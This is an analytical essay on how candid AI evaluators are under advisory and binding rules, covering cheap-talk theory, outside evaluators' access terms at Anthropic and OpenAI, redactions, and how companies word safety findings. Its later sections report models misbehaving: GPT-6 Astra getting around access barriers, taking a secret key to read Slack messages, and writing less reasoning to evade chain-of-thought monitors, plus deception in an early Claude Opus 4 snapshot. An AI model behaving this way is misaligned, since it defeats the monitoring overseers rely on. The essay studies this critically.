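People who expect to be overruled may give different advice than they otherwise would. They might exaggerate to get attention, or soften a warning that seems unlikely to change anything. Researchers who count how often the FDA follows its advisers can't tell from those counts whether this has happened.

No study appears to have compared how fully evaluators report what they believe, including doubts and unwelcome conclusions, under advisory and binding rules. Economic theory gives some reason to expect vaguer advice when the recipient can ignore it. At AI companies, though, evaluators' candour probably depends at least as much on who gives them access, who pays them and who can remove parts of their reports.

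### Why advice becomes vague

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an expert who knows something that a decision-maker does not. The expert can send any message without a direct penalty, and nobody can check it. The decision-maker then does whatever seems best and can't promise beforehand to follow the advice. Both know that they want slightly different outcomes.

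Suppose only the evaluator knows the risk of Larch, the hypothetical new model. The risk is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The chief executive chooses a level of caution, from 0 (release Larch freely) to 1 (lock it away), and wants it to equal the risk. The evaluator wants it to be 0.1 higher than the risk. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the caution they wanted and the caution they got, so a gap of 0.2 is four times as bad as a gap of 0.1.

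Suppose the executive takes every report at face value. An evaluator who finds a risk of 0.2 but wants the executive to act as if it were 0.3 will report 0.3. Once the executive notices and subtracts 0.1 from every report, the evaluator adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, and soon the executive can't infer the risk from the exact number reported.

A rougher report can still be believable. With a gap of 0.1, the evaluator can credibly give at most two different reports, "low" for risks below 0.3 and "high" for risks above it. An executive who hears "low" knows only that the risk is between 0 and 0.3, and chooses the midpoint, 0.15. After "high", the executive chooses 0.65.

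The line falls at 0.3 because an evaluator who finds exactly that risk has no preference between the two reports. This evaluator wants caution of 0.4, and the executive's two possible choices, 0.15 and 0.65, are both 0.25 away. At a slightly lower risk the evaluator does better by reporting "low", and at a slightly higher risk by reporting "high", so the evaluator has no reason to misreport. A line at 0.5 would give the evaluator a reason to misreport. The executive would then choose 0.25 or 0.75, and an evaluator who found a risk of 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and so would report "high" when the truth was "low".

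A third report isn't possible, because the evaluator stays honest at the boundaries between categories only if each category is 0.4 wider than the one below it, and three such categories don't fit between 0 and 1.

When the executive chooses the midpoint of a range, the average squared error is the square of the range's width divided by 12. The evaluator says "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70% of the time, so the executive's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. If the evaluator's choice were binding, caution would always be 0.1 higher than the executive wanted, and the loss would be 0.1², or 0.01, so the executive would do better by giving up the decision.

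With a gap of 0.3, no information gets through at all. Wherever the two of them draw the line, an evaluator just below it would rather say "high", so the executive learns to ignore the report and always chooses 0.5. Making the evaluator's choice binding is then slightly worse for the executive:

| Expected loss | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive, if the finding is advisory | 0.031 | 0.083 |
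| Executive, if it is binding | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Evaluator, if the finding is advisory | 0.041 | 0.173 |
| Evaluator, if it is binding | 0 | 0 |

Wouter Dessein reached the general result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A decision-maker does better to delegate to a better-informed expert than to ask for advice, as long as their disagreement is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the Larch example, the executive should delegate if the gap is below about 0.29. Dessein also found that delegating but keeping the right to reject the expert's choice is usually worse for the executive than delegating fully, unless the disagreement is extreme.

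A chief executive could accept this argument for binding findings out of self-interest. But the executive's loss may be the wrong measure. If the public wants as much caution as the evaluator does, the evaluator's rows in the table also show the public's losses. In that case, the public gains most from a binding rule when the gap is 0.3, and at that gap the executive has a reason to refuse one.

Nobody in the example lies once the meanings of the two reports have settled. The evaluator says "high" only when the risk is above 0.3, but an executive who hears "high" can't tell a risk of 0.35 from one of 0.95.

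### Where the model doesn't fit AI testing

The expert in Crawford and Sobel's model can't back up the advice with evidence, but much of what AI evaluators report can be checked. When SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of certain dangerous requests, OpenAI could test this itself. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed separately in 1981 that people tend to disclose checkable evidence. If the executive knows that a test took place, silence about the score suggests that it doesn't support the evaluator's case, so the evaluator might as well reveal it.

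This reasoning doesn't cover tests that nobody ran, and it applies less to judgments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could count how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in a simulation, but whether the model would do the same in the real world was a matter of opinion. Evaluators will therefore probably be more candid about scores than about what the scores mean for a launch. That fits how outside testers behave, since few are as blunt as Apollo Research was about an early version of Claude Opus 4. But the others may have different reasons for reporting only the results, such as thinking that the launch decision isn't theirs to make.

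The model also assumes that the expert gives advice once. AI evaluators usually hope to test the next AI model too, and if they call every risk "high", executives will stop listening. Concern for their reputation should generally make evaluators more accurate, but it can also make them less candid. Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that advisers who want to be believed later may hold back a true message now if it would make them look biased. An evaluator known for alarmism might keep quiet about a moderate danger so that executives will listen to a warning about a severe one.

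People are also more honest than the theory predicts, at least in laboratories. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested Crawford and Sobel's model in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). One player saw a number and sent a message about it to a second player, whose choice of action then affected both players' earnings. As the model predicted, messages became less informative when the players' interests were further apart. But senders told the truth more often than predicted, and receivers trusted them more. The players had only small sums at stake, and their careers didn't depend on the messages.

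Perhaps the biggest difference is the direction of the bias. The evaluator in the example wants extra caution, but one who depends on a company for access may prefer to avoid trouble. If the evaluator instead wants 0.1 less caution than the executive, the line moves to 0.7. "Low" then covers everything up to 0.7, and the executive hears a warning about only the worst 30% of risks.

Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's work on the pressure researchers face when they rely on a company's infrastructure. These researchers have a reason to avoid findings that might lead the company to cut off their access, even if nobody censors them. Some researchers who probe models uninvited also risk legal threats. A binding rule would not solve this problem, because it would give the decision to evaluators who were already inclined to go easy on the company.

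### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses?

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran there. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

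For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if they were accurate. The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The changes were made together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

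AI companies' arrangements are much closer to Gujarat's old system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading developers as largely controlling what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Commissioning an evaluation creates a conflict of interest, and a company that invites an evaluator in without paying still sets the terms. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate those who pay from those who evaluate, and they discuss collecting the money in a fund and distributing it to qualified organisations. They work for organisations in the evaluation business, so they have a stake in how it develops, but the Gujarat results support their proposal.

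Several evaluators already refuse money from the companies they evaluate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, receives computing, devices and workspace from OpenAI but no fee.

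Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but these evaluators still need the company's permission to do their work. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the work starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those checks are sensible, but a company with this power could also turn away a persistent critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why.

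Goodfire, another of the four, is in a more awkward position. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire will use its tools for studying how models work internally to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but we shouldn't expect a company OpenAI might buy to be as frank in public as METR.

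### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic announced its terms for six METR staff on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced arrangements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements that have the most detailed public terms.

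| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who aren't pre-approved | No terms announced |
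| What the company can remove | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Describe them and say whether they were justified | Explain how they affect its conclusions | Say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

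The categories of material Anthropic can remove from METR's reports include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. The company can't block the reports, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian account of the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). On paper, this is clearly the better arrangement for an evaluator who wants to speak freely. METR can look widely, talk to anyone willing, and complain in public if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

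OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December and warns that the access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR has somewhat more freedom at OpenAI because it can set its own priorities when looking for misbehaviour, but its assessment covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

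The rule on conversations probably restricts candour most. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. The rule is reasonable, because an engineer might be mistaken or repeating gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

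But the rule may also discourage employees who aren't on the approved list from raising concerns, because they know Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that talking to staff helps outsiders find their blind spots. Von Arx noted that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

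Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because many of the employees who raised alarms at OpenAI and Anthropic in November were worried about unreleased models. An evaluator could find that such a model deceives its users and be unable to tell the public.

Transluce's terms are quite strong in one respect. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes there. The findings remain advisory, but they will reach people outside the company's management who have the power to halt a release. An evaluator with that audience has good reason to be frank, even about things it can't publish.

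OpenAI also has rules for all four assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually restrict people from taking a job with a company they have just assessed. If OpenAI's rules do this, they address a temptation for the assessors' staff, who have the skills that AI companies pay most for.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR's first big report after Anthropic's October announcement came out on November 5. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, though the announced terms allowed removals in only a few narrow categories. METR had started work in August, so it may have been operating under an earlier agreement.

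In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence" METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster.

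These redactions made METR's findings harder to check and put readers closer to the situation in Crawford and Sobel's model. Anthropic can compare METR's conclusions with the evidence, while everyone else has to decide how far to trust METR. On November 27, the chair of the British House of Commons' business committee wrote to Anthropic about the report and asked about the basis for the redactions. On December 4, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the missing material but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

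Anthropic's reason is plausible. If METR had published exactly how the company speeds up its research, rivals could have copied it, and the whole field might have moved faster. Still, committee members could have read the evidence in confidence, and White's letter doesn't offer that. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, had warned in September about relying on private judgments. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is immature and that auditors have no settled methods to apply. If experts can't see the evidence, they can't work out better methods either.

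METR had run into fewer restrictions earlier in the year, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The topic may explain the difference, because details of how a company speeds up its research are more useful to a rival than details of how its agents might misbehave. If so, evaluators with deeper access to a company may have less freedom to report what they see.

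### How frank have evaluators been?

METR has been franker than the theory of dependence would suggest. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job.

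METR added that it would probably disagree with Anthropic if it had only the company's evidence. It relied on other evidence in agreeing that the risk was very low, including its own tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated a whole field since its release.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was critical again. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This matters because a threshold can trigger safeguards only if the company notices that a model has reached it.

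As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic did not punish METR for the first review. It gave METR much deeper access a few months later. This weakens the idea that honest evaluators soon lose access, though a company that tolerates criticism from METR might tolerate less from another evaluator.

Both reviews criticise Anthropic's reasoning but accept its conclusion that the risk is low. The simplest explanation is that METR believes the risk is low. But an evaluator that wanted to stay on good terms with a company might write something similar, because it is easier to tell a company that its evidence is weak than that its model is dangerous. We would learn more about METR's independence from a case where it thought the danger was high.

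Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

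METR's staff lack authority over Anthropic. Anthropic likens them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. The effect of METR's social ties is harder to assess. Its published criticisms are specific and sometimes embarrassing, which suggests that friendship hasn't stopped it from speaking up. Friends could still influence which worries METR considers reasonable, and readers couldn't detect that from its reports.

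Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six who would spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control in training, in tests and in use inside OpenAI. Less than three weeks later, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had reduced the full scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

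EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. That would be convenient for OpenAI, intentionally or not, because a company doesn't need to suppress an unwelcome conclusion if the evaluator never sees enough to reach one. Apollo could complain openly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right seems more useful than it first looked, since it lets an evaluator apply pressure while the company can still change its mind.

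Public complaints come from evaluators who chose to speak, so they can't show how many others kept quiet. Published reports can't show this either, because readers can't see the doubts an evaluator left out.

### What keeps employees quiet

Research on other workplaces gives some idea of why people stay silent. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Most had at some point been worried about something at work and not told their boss. The most common reason was a fear of being seen as a troublemaker and damaging relationships. Some also thought speaking up would make no difference, which is the reason we would expect evaluators to have for staying silent when their findings are advisory.

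FDA scientists also advise managers who can overrule them, and they reported more serious fears in a 2006 survey. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent questionnaires to nearly 6,000 of them and received about 1,000 replies. Around 40% of those who replied said they couldn't voice concerns about public health openly without fear of retaliation, and more than a third said the same about raising them inside the agency. The response rate was low, and unhappy scientists may have been more likely to reply. The survey also included no comparable group whose findings were binding, so it can't show that the power to block a drug would have made scientists more candid.

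In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company soon dropped the terms. Still, evaluators inside the company had worked under these terms for years, and the threat could have kept them quiet even if it was never carried out.

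The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and asked for a way to raise those concerns anonymously with their company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In 2026, the employees who described their fears about unreleased models to Axios also spoke anonymously.

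Staff inside the companies have often been quite direct. The GPT-4o testers mentioned an unease they couldn't explain, and two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn about poor monitoring. Presumably they all knew that the executives could ignore them, but they lacked safe access to anyone else. A strong channel to a board or regulator might therefore improve candour more than making findings binding would.

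### Would a veto make evaluators tamer?

Giving evaluators the power to stop a launch might not make them more candid, because it could change who gets the job. A chief executive who can overrule an adviser loses little by appointing someone blunt, but would look harder for someone unlikely to object if the adviser could block a product worth billions.

Suppose ten serious problems arise over several years. A blunt reviewer without a veto objects to eight of them, and the executive heeds half of the objections, so the company fixes four. If the reviewer's role carries a veto, the executive appoints someone milder, who objects to only three. The company has to fix all three, one fewer than before, and it never hears about five problems that the blunt reviewer would have raised. The veto would be an improvement only if the milder reviewer objected to at least five.

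These numbers are invented, and the effect could be small in practice. Executives are also tempted to appoint agreeable people under advisory rules, because a blunt adviser can still embarrass them if the advice leaks or turns up in a lawsuit. But the argument is strong where the person whose launch is at stake appoints the advisers, as at OpenAI. If OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a veto and changed nothing else, the group could well become less outspoken within a year or two.

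The other objection to a veto is that it makes testers more reluctant to report what they find. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that Larch has a dangerous fault. If the finding is advisory, the tester can mention it and let others investigate. If it automatically stops the launch, reporting it will probably delay hundreds of colleagues for nothing. Many people would wait until they were surer, and by then Larch might be in use. Under such a rule, the GPT-4o testers might not have reported their feeling that something was "slightly off".

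A company could avoid much of this by separating testing from launch decisions. Testers would report anything that bothered them, without penalty, and a different body would decide whether to stop the launch. That body would also need members whom the chief executive didn't choose. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee roughly fits this description, and Zico Kolter's testimony that it had twice asked for a delay suggests that having power over launches hasn't made it entirely unwilling to object.

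In the Gujarat experiment, the state's regulator could use an auditor's report against a factory, so these reports had more force than most findings about AI models. The auditors whom factories hired and paid were very often dishonest. When the researchers changed how auditors got the work, what they earned and whether anyone checked their measurements, the auditors became much more truthful, even though their reports had as much force as before. Evaluators can therefore be honest when their findings have real consequences, but probably not if the company that would suffer those consequences also picks them.

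## How are findings worded when someone else decides?

A frank evaluator has little influence if someone softens the report before the decision-maker reads it. In the best-documented case, a director at Google reportedly deleted her reviewers' advice to block the chatbot Bard. Such edits rarely become public. Companies also write most of the published accounts of their own models, so they choose what comes first, what to compare a result with and how firmly to state it. For example, OpenAI disclosed the main bad news about GPT-6 Astra in its safety overview but hedged it much more than the good news around it.

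### What changed in the Bard assessment

In March 2023, two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group assessed the risks of Bard, a chatbot Google was about to release. They thought it wasn't ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the launch. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The Times cited two people familiar with the process.

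Gennai told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She said of the recommendation that reviewers weren't supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. In Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), she said she sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with more training, better guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

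Neither version of the assessment is public, so we can't tell whether the risks looked milder after Gennai's changes. But even if she did add risks, the senior leaders seem to have received a list without the advice to stop. This matters because leaders can accept every risk on a long list without overruling anyone, but they have to reject a recommendation openly.

They probably knew that some staff objected. In February, an employee had written in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people saw the message. Another employee found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Still, a complaint in a chat group is easier to ignore than a formal finding from the people whose job is to assess the product.

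Calling Bard an experiment gave Gennai a reason to exclude the reviewers from the launch decision. It may also have made the public more tolerant, and employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had counted on this since December 2022. A limited launch can be reasonable, since fewer people suffer from the faults and the company learns about them sooner, but the reviewers could have weighed those benefits themselves, so the benefits don't justify excluding them. Two years later, Google explained the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model "experimental".

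Google had also tried to change the wording of research. In January 2022, it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper warning that the biggest models were more vulnerable to attack and posed unusual privacy risks. Communications Today reports that Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, even though a private executive presentation warned of similar privacy problems. El Mhamdi refused to make them and released the paper through a university.

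### "Cannot rule out" and "precautionary"

Without deleting anything, a company can also leave readers unsure how worried to be. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, it wrote that it "cannot rule out that further testing will show" that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons.

An executive can act on this wording without waiting for proof, but readers can't tell from it whether the probability is 2% or 60%.

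Intelligence analysts ran into the same problem in 1951, when they told American policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant odds ranging from about 20% to 80%.

Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, didn't need ASL-3. This helped readers place Claude Opus 4 somewhere between Sonnet 4 and a model that would need ASL-4. Several outside red-teamers had also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested", which sounds more alarming than "cannot rule out".

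This kind of hedge is most informative when it is temporary. For example, OpenAI first wrote that GPT-6 Astra "might reach" its Critical threshold, and within a month wrote that the model "meets" it.

Developers also use the word "precautionary". Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action", and OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology. This wording lets an executive approve safeguards without conceding that the model is dangerous, and remove them later if better evidence allows it. However, it may also make the evidence sound weaker than it is.

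Astra passed the warning mark on three biology tests, but one of those results was close to a judgment call. Astra got 63% of the questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge right, short of the 80% mark, but it refused to answer many of them. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This was the cautious choice, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly.

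OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests may now be too easy to reveal differences between strong models. So "precautionary" could mean either that OpenAI doubts Astra is dangerous or that its tests can no longer show whether it is. To its credit, OpenAI says laboratory studies might settle the question. But it has been taking this precaution since July 2025, and the word becomes less informative the longer this continues.

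### Better than the last model

"GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" is one of the headings in OpenAI's safety overview. The comparison is meaningful. Many alignment tests try to provoke bad behaviour, so the raw rates don't predict what customers will see, but a large fall from one model to the next suggests real progress. OpenAI reports these results, among others:

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
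|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work, with the default rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Showed signs of knowing that the coding tasks were a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

An executive who has to decide whether the new model is safe enough can't do so from a comparison alone. Astra improved greatly on the first test but still tried to get around almost one barrier in five. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low and that its other controls would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

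The third result appears in the overview as "roughly half as many flags". Astra had 34 flags and Sol had 73 in about 54,000 tasks. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce around 630 serious flags. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. An executive can't tell from "half as many" how often such cases would occur, or that Astra searched for passwords and keys more often than Sol.

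### Warnings about an early version

Anthropic's system card quotes Apollo Research's advice against deploying Claude Opus 4, but replaces Apollo's name for the model with "the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot" in square brackets. The label was accurate, and readers needed it to know which version Apollo had tested. It also made the warning sound out of date, although Apollo had not retested the model to find out whether it was.

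When Anthropic measured dangerous abilities, it compiled the scores of every snapshot to decide which safeguards the model needed, so a high score from an early snapshot could count against the finished model. But when Apollo found frequent deception in an early snapshot, Anthropic judged that later training had largely solved the problem.

This is partly reasonable, because if one version of a model shows a skill, the others could probably show it too, whereas developers retrain models specifically to change their behaviour.

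### When advice becomes an observation

Gennai reportedly turned a recommendation into a list of risks. Outside testers often make no recommendations and report only what they observed. While testing Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed that OpenAI's interface often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated hacking tasks. AISI wrote that if this continued after launch, it "could undermine reasoning-based monitoring" that relied on the summaries.

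The natural recommendation would have been to fix the summaries before the launch. If AISI had made it, outsiders could have checked later whether OpenAI followed it. AISI instead made an observation, which didn't require a response, and OpenAI published it without one.

AISI may have given firmer advice privately. Reporting only observations also protects a tester's credibility, since AISI could count the missing summaries but couldn't know how OpenAI would set up the finished product. But the executive then has to work out what the observations imply, and may not do so carefully with a launch date to meet.

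### Should safety advice be "non-disruptive"?

OpenAI asks its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to keep recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible," a request that can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the clause makes SAG's advice more useful. An executive who hears only that a model isn't ready doesn't know what to fix. Feedback from the testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off" had this problem, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. Specific requests are also harder to refuse, because refusing an easy fix looks worse than refusing an indefinite delay. The clause covers only the remedies SAG proposes, so SAG can still find the safeguards inadequate, however disruptive that conclusion may be.

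On the other reading, the clause lowers what SAG asks for. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has a 4 in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm. Repairing a filter would take a week and reduce this to 2 in 1,000. Retraining the model would take three months and reduce it to 1 in 1,000. Both would mitigate the risk, but the repair is far less disruptive, so SAG recommends it. If that is all SAG writes, the chief executive never learns that retraining would halve the remaining risk.

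SAG's formal options have the same effect, because none of them is to advise against deployment without proposing something further. An adviser who sees a problem but no solution can only propose more tests.

Researchers can't recommend a targeted fix for a problem until they know its cause. When OpenAI released Astra, for example, it was still investigating why the model had become so much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought.

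The clause therefore works well for faults that engineers understand and badly for the ones they don't, which may be the more dangerous kind. SAG could avoid most of the harm by describing both the least disruptive remedy and the safest one, with an estimate of how much they differ. It may already do this, but outsiders can't see its recommendations.

### How OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI published a safety overview with seven points, which it called the most important things to know about the safety of the launch. In order, they were:

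1. Astra has Critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI has strengthened its protections.
2. Astra resists jailbreaks much better than earlier models.
3. It is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.
4. OpenAI is monitoring customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour.
5. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.
6. It behaves more responsibly when browsing and doing office work.
7. It is safer in high-risk conversations.

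Starting with the Critical rating was candid, though OpenAI had already announced it two days earlier. The newer bad news, that monitoring had become less reliable, came fifth, after readers had learned that OpenAI was extending its monitoring to customers. The opposite order would have made the extension look more like a response to a problem than a bonus.

The fifth point is the longest, and much of it is frank. OpenAI writes that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. But it says the findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. It adds that Astra doesn't seem able to hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text, and that it breaks security rules less often than Sol.

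All of that matches the full system card, but the card is more worrying. In it, OpenAI calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", and part of the drop appeared in ordinary tests, where nobody had encouraged the model to hide anything. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target, and a monitor that could read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was in use, Astra wrote much less reasoning, sometimes none, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, even though OpenAI hadn't asked Astra to evade it.

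OpenAI also warns in the card that if future models decline in the same way, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current systems. The overview has no equivalent of this warning, which is probably the most important sentence on the subject. OpenAI promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but doesn't specify the limit.

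The overview also leaves out some good news. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. One less reassuring reason is that, in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra hid them more clumsily.

### Weighing alignment against monitoring

OpenAI's main argument for releasing Astra despite the monitoring problem was that the model behaves better. OpenAI wrote in the card that the alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model".

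Some of those results depend on the monitoring that had weakened. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI used a monitor to identify misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought. If Astra writes down less that incriminates it, the monitor will raise fewer flags even if Astra behaves no better. This can't explain the whole improvement, because in other tests OpenAI looked for actual attacks and found none by Astra. But "roughly half as many flags" is weaker evidence than it seems, and readers can't tell that from the overview.

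The overview also leaves out the attacks that AISI saw in its simulations and Apollo's warning that its own reassuring results proved little.

OpenAI's wording becomes more confident the further a document is from the test results. In the card, OpenAI warns against reading too much into a score of zero. In the overview, it calls Astra "better aligned" than Sol. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". That claim covers other companies' models too, but the alignment tests in the card compare Astra only with OpenAI's own.

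OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was blunter. About a day before the company announced the rollout, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", The Stack reports. He was writing about future development, so his statement didn't contradict the decision to release Astra, but it made the monitoring problem clearer than the fifth point of the overview did.

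### Do published tests support the companies' conclusions?

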